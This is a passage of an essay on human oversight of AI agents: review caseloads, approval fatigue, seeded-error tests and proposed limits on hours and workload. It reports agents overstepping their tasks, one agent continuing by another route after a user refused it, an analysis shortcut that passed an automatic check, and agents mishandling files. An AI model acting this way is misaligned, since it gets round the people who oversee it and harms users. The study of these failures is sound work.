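People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence from real work counts against the idea that people can never catch errors, but it doesn't justify a policy that leaves working conditions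 to chance. Ben Green's proposal would still allow oversight that an agency had shown to work.

Others reply that a human can be useful without catching many errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity or being accountable for the outcome, and argues that lawmakers should specify which role they want and support it. The foreclosure cases are an example of accountability. Stephan's signature protected hardly anyone when he wrote it. But because he had sworn that he had personal knowledge of the facts, a borrower's lawyer could question him under oath, and his answers helped start the investigations that led to the settlement, though he had signed tens of thousands of documents by then.

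In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts much of the diagnosis but would keep the overseers and design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Approval before use also doesn't ensure careful review afterwards, because an agency could prove that its officials catch errors when they have ten minutes per case, win approval, and then double the caseload. Ben Green's proposal is for government, and insurers, banks and recruitment agencies don't need to win a public vote.

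### When a quick signature is reasonable

Whether someone signed too quickly depends on what they were attesting to. Stephan said he did roughly this: compare four figures with a screen. He could probably do that in 72 seconds, but he could not also verify everything else he swore to. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Signing speed can prove that a review did not happen, but not that the decision was wrong. Someone may also have done the careful work earlier, for example by checking the list of acceptable diagnoses before the software applied it to thousands of similar claims.

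Whether skipping the individual check does harm depends on the errors it would have caught. In money terms, a check is worth making if

**error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > cost of the check**

Suppose the recruitment agency has an AI agent that approves its employees' taxi receipts, and one in 200 is wrong by an average of ten euros. A batch of 1,000 receipts would then contain five errors, worth 50 euros in total. A reviewer who costs 30 euros an hour and spends a minute on each receipt would need almost 17 hours, so even a perfect check would cost 500 euros to save 50. She can reasonably glance at the total and approve the batch, as long as she doesn't certify that she read every receipt. The agency bears the loss itself and can recover the money later.

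Cigna's denials are harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows how many are wrong, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim for a $350 blood test Cigna rejected through PXDX, won only when an outside reviewer examined his records seven months after the test. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a four-minute check costs $10. If that check catches 60 per cent of wrong $350 denials, it is worth making when more than about one denial in 21 is wrong.

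Now suppose an insurer's AI agent proposes to stop paying for 1,000 patients' rehabilitation, and 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong. Each mistake costs a patient $10,000. Having a doctor spend ten minutes on each file costs $25,000 in total and, with the same 60 per cent catch rate, prevents 30 mistakes worth $300,000. The review would be worth its cost even if only one proposal in 240 were wrong. Appeals are a poor substitute because few patients file them. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023. At that rate, six of the 50 wrongly treated patients would appeal, and the other 44 would go without care or pay for it themselves. But the insurer has to pay for the care whenever its doctor catches a mistake, so a careful review could cost it up to $325,000 more than a quick signature.

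## What is happening to people who supervise AI agents now?

In early 2026, companies used AI agents heavily for programming and hardly at all for other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so most of the evidence on people who supervise agents comes from programmers. Unlike the doctors who had to sign insurance denials, none of the people studied had a known legal duty to review what the software did. Studies also tend not to distinguish between reviewers having more to check, working longer hours, and checking less closely, although each can happen without the others.

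### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

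Output roughly doubled by the tenth month, and review changed with it:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
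| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. But a smaller share got any human review, so the number each person actually reviewed rose by perhaps 60 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' capacity for detailed review apparently did not grow with the number of pull requests.

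An approval without comment isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change. The study by He and colleagues had no record of how long reviewers spent reading. It found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, but a pull request may spend most of that time waiting.

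The company evidently did not insist on human review. Nearly a third of pull requests had none, and late in the study the company began letting software approve some of them. An oversight requirement would have ruled that out. Unless the company hired more reviewers or accepted delays, each person would have had about twice as many pull requests to approve as before, and the quickest way through them would have been to approve without comment.

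Code quality did not visibly fall with less human review, which counts against the simple prediction that it would. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or people dropped the reviews that had rarely found anything.

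He and colleagues are cautious about this result, because counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Errors also surface sooner in software than in recruitment, where nobody reverses the rejection of a good candidate.

The picture in open-source software is similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30 per cent. Because their rate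 was already low in early 2024, agents can't account for the whole difference between them and other contributors.

In He's company too, an AI-written pull request was about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. So when there is too much code to review, reviewers seem more likely to give all of it less attention than to neglect changes because an AI wrote them.

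In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The data did not support the idea that this removes the difficulty of reviewing large volumes of code. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because the amount of code waiting for review has already grown.

### Longer days or fuller ones?

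The developers in He's study also worked somewhat more. They were active on an average of 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and off-hours activity rose from 7 to 11 per cent. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The company had asked for more code, not more oversight, so the longer hours did not come from a duty to review.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Employees could use AI tools but did not have to. The researchers observed them in person two days a week and interviewed more than 40. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), their *Harvard Business Review* article, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during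 more of the day, often without being asked. People sent prompts over lunch, or one last prompt before leaving their desks so that the AI could continue without them.

Review was part of the extra work. Designers and product managers had begun to write code with AI, and engineers were correcting it, often in chat threads or at a colleague's desk. A caseload limit would not cover this review, because nobody assigns or counts it. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that people described excitement while prompting but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

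Ranganathan and Ye studied one company, without a comparison group, and their article gives no figures for hours worked. The study is good evidence of how work can spread into breaks and evenings, but not of how often this happens or how many hours it adds.

A larger survey measured time spent on AI but not the length of the working week. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, Britain and Australia in late 2025 and early 2026, with researchers from several universities. Office workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", according to InternetUA's *Замість полегшення — вигорання* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the survey. Botsitting covers supplying the AI with background information as well as checking and correcting its output, so review alone must take less time.

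Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that the same workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week. If they had not already subtracted the time spent botsitting, their net saving was 4.6 hours. Both figures are the workers' own estimates. Glean has a commercial reason to stress the lost time, because it blames AI tools that lack context and sells software meant to provide it. The survey covered ordinary AI use at work, whether or not anyone required the checking.

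Nearly seven in ten AI users surveyed admitted to passing on AI-generated work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't have defended, according to HR Dive. The survey question combined these three failings, so the share who had skipped review altogether may be much smaller.

BCG, a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI, surveyed 1,488 American workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of the AI users surveyed had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue, at some point. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, people whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12 per cent more mental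 fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

This suggests that supervising AI can be tiring even without longer hours. But the survey can't show that the supervision caused the fatigue. Axios quotes one of the researchers as saying that the people affected were seen as very high performers, who may take on more of everything. The headline of Rogelberg's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026) also goes too far in saying that AI is making workers more exhausted and not more productive. Respondents felt more productive with up to three AI tools, and felt less productive only when they used more than three.

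The longest reported hours are at companies that build AI. *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. One former OpenAI employee reported working at least 70 hours most weeks. These accounts come from interviews with an unstated number of people, and neither company responded to the BBC. The employees attributed the hours to deadlines and competition between companies, and none of them mentioned a duty to supervise agents. Their accounts do show that people can still work long weeks when they have the best AI tools available.

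### Clicking "approve"

The best data on depth come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user for permission before it acted, which made the user a human in the loop. Anthropic says people spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though the agent may work by itself for much of that time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people think about plans but click through commands. That is plausible, although users may also reject a plan just because they would prefer a different one.

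To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. A mistake planted among real items to test whether reviewers catch it is called a seeded error. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

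The catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the people who saw it late may have been the ones who had clicked quickly from the start.

The testers also had no code of their own to protect, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for motivation alone to explain. Human refusals added almost nothing to the automated check, since the testers blocked only six commands that it would have let through. They might have caught more such commands if they had seen a handful of prompts instead of dozens.

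Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking people for fewer approvals. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most subscription plans, and users step in mainly when its check blocks something. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It reports that auto-mode users at business customers produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which adds to the queue for whoever reviews the finished code.

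Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. According to earlier Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

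These users were still overseeing the agent, but they were moving from approving each action to monitoring it and stepping in when needed. Someone who knows the agent well may do better to watch for trouble than to approve every command. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent mistakes. Part of the change may also have come from some users simply replacing the default settings with ones they preferred as they got to know the product, as Anthropic notes in a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

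### When people refuse more often

People refused bad actions much more often in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants had to approve or refuse each action of an agent that sometimes went beyond what its task required. They allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions and refused the other 60 per cent. Each participant saw seven of these actions on average, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results fit the finding from baggage screening and other searches that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

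The information in an approval prompt also affects people's decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24 per cent with one that explained what the action would lead to. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, not from how they were arranged. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. Some rubber-stamp review may therefore be due to prompts that leave out important information, and more time with the same prompt would not fix that. A fuller prompt also takes time to read, so an employer who leaves the caseload unchanged may not get the same benefit.

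Refusing an agent's requests can also be frustrating. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, rather than trust. This matters if a company gives an agent more freedom because people approved its past requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents that mishandled files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. About a quarter of the reports describe flaws that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. Problems with user review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had too little information for the user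 to decide. A few reports involved both problems.

In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody looked at the prompts, so these are not examples of hurried reading. In the other kind of case, even a careful person might have approved. For example, a prompt that asks to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than user review did. None of these numbers is a failure rate, since people rarely report mistakes they catch in time.

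### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and they think extended use of AI weakens all three because people get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning answers and doing the work themselves. As agents improve, overseers need to step in less often and are less prepared when they have to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

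The argument combines two kinds of decline. Fatigue builds up within a session and should ease after a break. Loss of skill takes months and could happen even to reviewers who never work overtime. Limiting hours would do little about this unless reviewers also spent some of their working time doing the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of practice, along with enforced breaks and shifts, but don't say how long the shifts should be.

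Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk without offering measurements. Developers often train AI systems on user signals, including approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed explanations, which encourage quicker approval.

Anthropic's experiment now gives some direct support to the claim about fatigue, but the claim about lost skill rests mostly on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of deskilling in several fields, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were writing with an AI rather than supervising an agent. The closest evidence comes from developers who felt "cognitively distant" from code they had to review. They may have felt this way because they had lost skill, or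 just because they hadn't written the code.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for research on their users to keep up. The distinction is fair, but the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often had adapted at least somewhat.

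Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations are necessary but say that people rarely read them closely and may trust them too much. Participants in the experiment with fuller prompts made far fewer unsafe approvals, which is encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether they would keep reading the prompts at the end of a long day.

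The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has shown this yet and that the law already requires oversight. Anthropic's experiment is a more immediate challenge, because ordinary users were much worse than an automated check at catching dangerous commands. That result supports giving this kind of check to software, but it provides little evidence about decisions such as whom to hire, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

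### One fly instead of a group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, shows how much work a proper check can involve. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then an average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all the others.

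That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer was within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A reviewer who only compared the answer with the expected value would have approved it, but the same method could have produced a wrong result with different flies.

The lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs and the graph looks reasonable, but the labels no longer match what the fly was doing. A reviewer has to know about this kind of error to look for it.

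Passi and Singh also cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The recruitment agency's reviewer, with three minutes per application, could read a tenth of a record that long. No employer would pay for half an hour of review on every trivial task, so reviewers need a shorter record that still shows shortcuts like the single fly.

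The laboratory helps show what thorough checking requires, but the scientists there were testing agents, which gave them a reason to examine failures closely. Passi and Singh did not measure anyone's hours or caseload. They recommend that organisations which require oversight provide dedicated time, training and staff for it, instead of adding it to an already full workload. This is reasonable given how much work the checks took, but they have no data on what happens when an organisation doesn't do this. Their report is also not fully independent of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, because Samir Passi co-wrote both.

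### No test of shifts or caseloads

None of these studies experimentally varied the shift lengths or caseloads of people who oversee agents, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Companies may have run such tests privately.

Nobody has reported what happens to a person's catch rate in the tenth hour of a shift, or when prompts arrive three times as fast. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of caseload, because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled in a real workplace. But the agents and the automated reviewers changed over the same period, and there was no comparison group of reviewers whose load stayed the same. The data from Anthropic's testers come closest to testing the effect of time on task, but the only thing that varied was how many prompts the testers had seen within one session.

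The claim that long shifts would make people worse at overseeing agents therefore still rests on analogy with doctors and other workers, and the claim that large caseloads would do the same rests mostly on analogy with Pap tests. A company could test both claims directly by running a randomised trial of shifts and caseloads, like the one suggested earlier for the recruitment agency, and adding Anthropic's dangerous command at a random moment.

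## What limits on hours and caseload would hold up?

Nobody has measured how many of an AI agent's actions a person can properly review in a day, so the numbers in any limit will have to come from other jobs. We can work out the structure of a limit with arithmetic. Suppose the recruitment agency has grown, and its AI agents now produce 1,200 actions a day, of which 360 are decisions to reject or invite a candidate. The agents now also check references and write an assessment, so each decision takes six minutes to review. The other 840 actions are routine, such as booking an interview or asking for a missing document, and take a minute each to review.

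**review needed = 360 × 6 + 840 × 1 = 3,000 minutes a day**

A reviewer on an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks works for seven hours. If she spends 15 per cent of that time on messages, handovers and training, she has 357 minutes left for review.

**reviewers needed = 3,000 ÷ 357 = 8.4, so nine**

If the agency employs only four reviewers, either each of them reviews for 12.5 hours a day or the average time per action falls from 2.5 minutes to 1.2.

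### One limit or two

| Rule | What an agency with four reviewers can do | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| At most seven hours' work a day | Give each reviewer 300 actions, at 1.2 minutes each | Time per action |
| At least 2.5 minutes per action on average | Have each reviewer check actions for 12.5 hours | Length of the day |
| Both | Approve about 570 actions a day | Number of actions, unless the agency hires |

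The first row resembles what happened in the children's intensive care units that shortened doctors' shifts and gave each doctor more patients. Only the combined rule forces the agency to choose between hiring people and doing less work.

The daily limit for each reviewer should be in minutes of review needed, which is roughly what the Pap-test weights were for. The agency could then assign each reviewer at most 357 minutes' worth of actions a day, which might be 59 candidate decisions, 357 routine actions or some mixture. A maximum number of actions per person would not do both jobs. At 142 actions each, the agency would need nine reviewers, but it could give them four hours of other work a day, which would leave three hours for about 133 actions, or less than 1.4 minutes each. It could also assign one reviewer 142 candidate decisions, which need more than 14 hours, because a rejection would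 count the same as a reminder.

Neither limit works unless all supervision counts as working time. The agency could keep its four reviewers in the office for seven hours and have them approve the remaining actions from their phones in the evening, on what it calls standby. Each would do just over six and a half more hours of review, but her time sheet would show only the seven hours in the office. The American bill that would count monitoring a self-driving truck as driving time addresses the same gap. A rule for reviewers could count as working time any period in which a person has to watch a system or answer it within minutes. An employer could still have someone on call at night, but could not count those hours as her daily rest.

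### How many minutes does an action need?

The agency has an incentive to argue that a candidate decision takes less than six minutes. If it persuades an inspector that three minutes is enough, the total falls to 1,920 minutes and the agency needs six reviewers instead of nine. So the rule has to include a way of setting the times.

Some hospital researchers assess staffing by how much care each patient needs. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* compared the nursing hours that patients' conditions required with the hours available in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours a day, and the hospitals had 2.6. A count of patients per nurse would not have shown how ill the patients were.

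Timing reviewers at their usual pace isn't enough, because they may be skimming without realising it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault, so they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. If the agency asked reviewers like these whether they'd had enough time, they would probably say yes.

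Reid and colleagues suggest a better basis, which starts with people examining past actions, with ample time and resources, to establish which ones were wrong. The organisation then measures how many of those errors its reviewers catch under a normal workload. The agency could repeat this with two, four, six and eight minutes per decision to find the point at which reviewers given more time don't catch many more errors. It should run the test over whole shifts, not the short sessions that regulators relied on when they doubled the Pap-test limit. It should also include the time reviewers spend opening files and recording decisions.

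These measurements won't transfer from one system to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. On 1,200 actions a day, that is a difference of 115 reviews, which would occupy nearly two more people at six minutes per review. An agency that switches to a new version of its agent should therefore measure again, even if accuracy is about the same.

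Employers can fairly object that there is little evidence for any particular number. The 100-slide limit came from expert opinion, and Mark, who led a study of California's nurse staffing law, told Medical Xpress (2012) that researchers still didn't know the most effective ratio of nurses to patients. This uncertainty is a better reason to make a number provisional, with a set date for revising it, than to have no number. If the duty is only to provide "sufficient" staff, an employer can claim to meet it at almost any caseload, and nobody learns whether the caseload was too high.

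### Breaks and rotation

Airport security has one of the few rules on how long a person may check a computer's images without a break. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

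Airports usually meet the rule by rotating staff. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) describes teams whose members move between the screen and other positions, such as searching passengers by hand or helping them unload their belongings. Screeners keep working when they leave the screen, so the rule costs the airport less than if they spent that time in a break room.

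The 20-minute limit was a precaution. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no drop in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. Evidence from working airports suggests the right session length depends on the workload. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite a study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94 per cent of test threats at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. At a slower rate, detection stayed stable. Their own four-month trial, in which screeners could choose sessions of up to an hour, found the same pattern.

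Latscha and colleagues then analyzed 642,035 test images that 1,482 screeners had examined at one airport. Detection fell with time at the screen, and fell faster under a heavy load. Both effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. This supports limiting session length and pace together, but an employer may gain more from choosing and training good reviewers than from perfecting their timetable.

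If it copied the airport rule exactly, the agency would need eleven reviewers instead of nine, each spending at most 280 of her 420 working minutes on review. That is probably stricter than necessary for someone who can keep a file open as long as she likes. Screeners in the four-month trial said that sessions of about 32 minutes were best and that continuing became difficult after about 39. Sessions of half an hour would be a reasonable starting point where software delivers the next file automatically.

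A break also gives a reviewer rest only if work doesn't pile up in the meantime. A reviewer who returns to thirty extra actions and the same finishing time has to hurry to catch up. Assigning work based on the 357 minutes avoids this because breaks have already been subtracted from the working day.

### What nurse ratios achieved

Hospitals provide the best test of a legal caseload limit. A 1999 California law set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for each type of hospital unit, and they took effect in 2004. An older rule already required intensive care units to provide one nurse for every two patients.

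Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, compared hospitals that had too few nurses on their general wards before the law with hospitals that already had enough. Scott and colleagues studied logging devices the same way. Patients in the understaffed hospitals got 36 more minutes of nursing a day, or 58 when the figure is adjusted for how ill they were. So the hospitals did hire, and they did not cut other staff heavily to pay for it. The wage bill per patient day on those wards rose by 9 per cent.

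The hospitals also economised where the law let them. More than a third of the extra time came from nurses with a lower licence, and the registered nurses became younger and more recently qualified. Hospitals closed 16 beds on average, or 14 per cent of the affected wards' capacity. Anyone writing a rule for reviewers should expect both responses. The rule needs a competence requirement, or an employer could fill the nine posts with people who can't judge a candidate. An employer that would rather reduce its output than hire should be free to do so.

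It is less clear whether patients benefited. Heart-attack patients went home about 5 per cent sooner with no increase in readmissions, which Raja takes as a sign of better care, but their death rate in hospital did not change. Cook, Gaynor and Taylor (2012), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, also found that the law increased staffing where it had been too low, but no evidence that it made patients safer. Raja suggests that earlier studies stopped too soon, because the reduction in the length of hospital stays grew from 2.6 per cent in the first year to 6.9 per cent after three. New nurses may have needed time to become good at the job.

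Queensland's results are more favourable. In 2016 the Australian state limited nurses in selected hospitals to an average of four patients each, according to Penn Today. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, before the change and two years after it. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11 per cent where the ratios applied and did not change significantly elsewhere. Readmissions rose in the comparison hospitals but not in those with the ratios. The researchers estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses.

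Whether the ratios caused all this is less certain. The state chose which hospitals had to meet them, so those hospitals may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the data cover only two points in time, too few to show whether they were already improving. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures, and the state health department helped fund the study. Still, hospitals that reduced their workload by one patient per nurse had 7 per cent lower odds of death, as one would expect if the extra nurses were responsible.

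Most other research on nurse staffing is weaker. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a review of 35 studies, nearly all of which compared hospitals at a single time, so the well-staffed hospitals may have been better in general. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* followed 626,313 admissions in England and found that each day early in a stay when the ward had fewer registered nurses than its average was associated with an 8 per cent higher risk of death. Comparing a ward with itself removes many of the differences between hospitals, but other things may also go wrong on the days when a ward is short of nurses.

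These studies show that a caseload limit can change staffing, with some evidence that patients benefit. They don't show what a jump from four reviewers to nine would do, because California's hospitals raised their staffing by only about a fifth. The agency's cost would also be proportionally much larger. Five more reviewers at 240 euros a day each would cost it 1,200 euros a day, or one euro per action. Queensland's public health system pays for both nurses and hospital beds, so it keeps the savings from better care. The agency would be paying for checks that mainly benefit candidates, so it is unlikely to hire the extra reviewers voluntarily.

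### Slowing the agents to match the reviewers

Nine reviewers together have 3,213 minutes a day, only 7 per cent more than an average day requires. Suppose the agents produce 1,500 actions one day, in the usual mix. Reviewing them all would take 3,750 minutes, so about 215 actions have to wait. With 213 spare minutes on each normal day, the reviewers need three days to catch up. Without a rule for handling the waiting actions, a manager may ask everyone to go a little faster.

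Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the work exceeds it, the organisation must delay the agents, pause those with lower priority or add reviewers. Software can do the first two automatically. It already holds actions at the approval checkpoint, so it could add up the minutes of review waiting there and stop agents from starting new tasks when the total passes, say, one day's capacity. For a person on the loop, the equivalent is a limit on how many agents may run at once.

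The California hospitals did something similar when they closed beds. This did little harm because they had spare beds, and the share in use rose only to 64 per cent. Delay can do more harm elsewhere, for example to a courier waiting for a platform to restore her account. Urgent cases should therefore go first, and nobody should have to wait to stop an agent that is causing damage. But managers and customers notice delays. If reviewers skim to keep up instead, the agency may not find out that it is short of staff.

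### Sending fewer actions to people

The easiest way to reduce the load is to let software approve some actions. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that this can also be safer. In one version of Turan's simulation, a reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. A filter decided which of 125 actions to send to the reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent about two thirds.

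The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from its assumption about fatigue. It also has only one reviewer. Under the same assumptions, five reviewers with 25 actions each would have missed nothing. The result therefore supports hiring as much as automating, and it best supports a limit on load per person.

Automation also reduces review time by less than it reduces the number of actions people review. If software approved all 840 routine actions, people would review 70 per cent fewer actions, but review time would fall by only 28 per cent, to 2,160 minutes, and the agency would still need seven reviewers. The agency would also have reason to call more actions routine, because moving 120 of the 360 candidate decisions into the one-minute group would cut the original requirement from nine reviewers to seven without making anything safer.

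Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review those that are irreversible, novel, uncertain, high in impact or directed outside the organisation. Booking an interview room seems suitable for automation, because someone will notice a double booking and can fix it. Asking for a missing document can work as a rejection that no person has reviewed, even though it looks just as harmless. This would happen if the agent overlooked a document the applicant had already sent, and the agency closes any application when the applicant doesn't reply within a week.

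Sorting is most likely to hide errors when it depends on the judgement that produced them. An agent that misreads a certificate will probably also be confident in its reading, so a filter that relies on its confidence will let the mistake through. It is safer for someone else to decide in advance which kinds of action need human review, based on their possible consequences. Sorting is also safer for tasks like booking rooms, where mistakes soon come to light without a reviewer, than for rejecting candidates, where they mostly don't.

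The agency can check its sorting by giving reviewers a random sample of the actions the software approved. Seven reviewers have 339 minutes left between them after the candidate decisions, enough to examine 42 of that day's 840 routine actions for eight minutes each. If 2 per cent of routine actions are harmful mistakes, about 17 get through every day, and the sample will contain about 17 over four working weeks. If careful reviewers find none among the 840 they sample in that time, the true rate is probably below 0.4 per cent, or about three a day. The agency can use that estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on what the mistakes do to people.

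### Letting employers justify their own schedules

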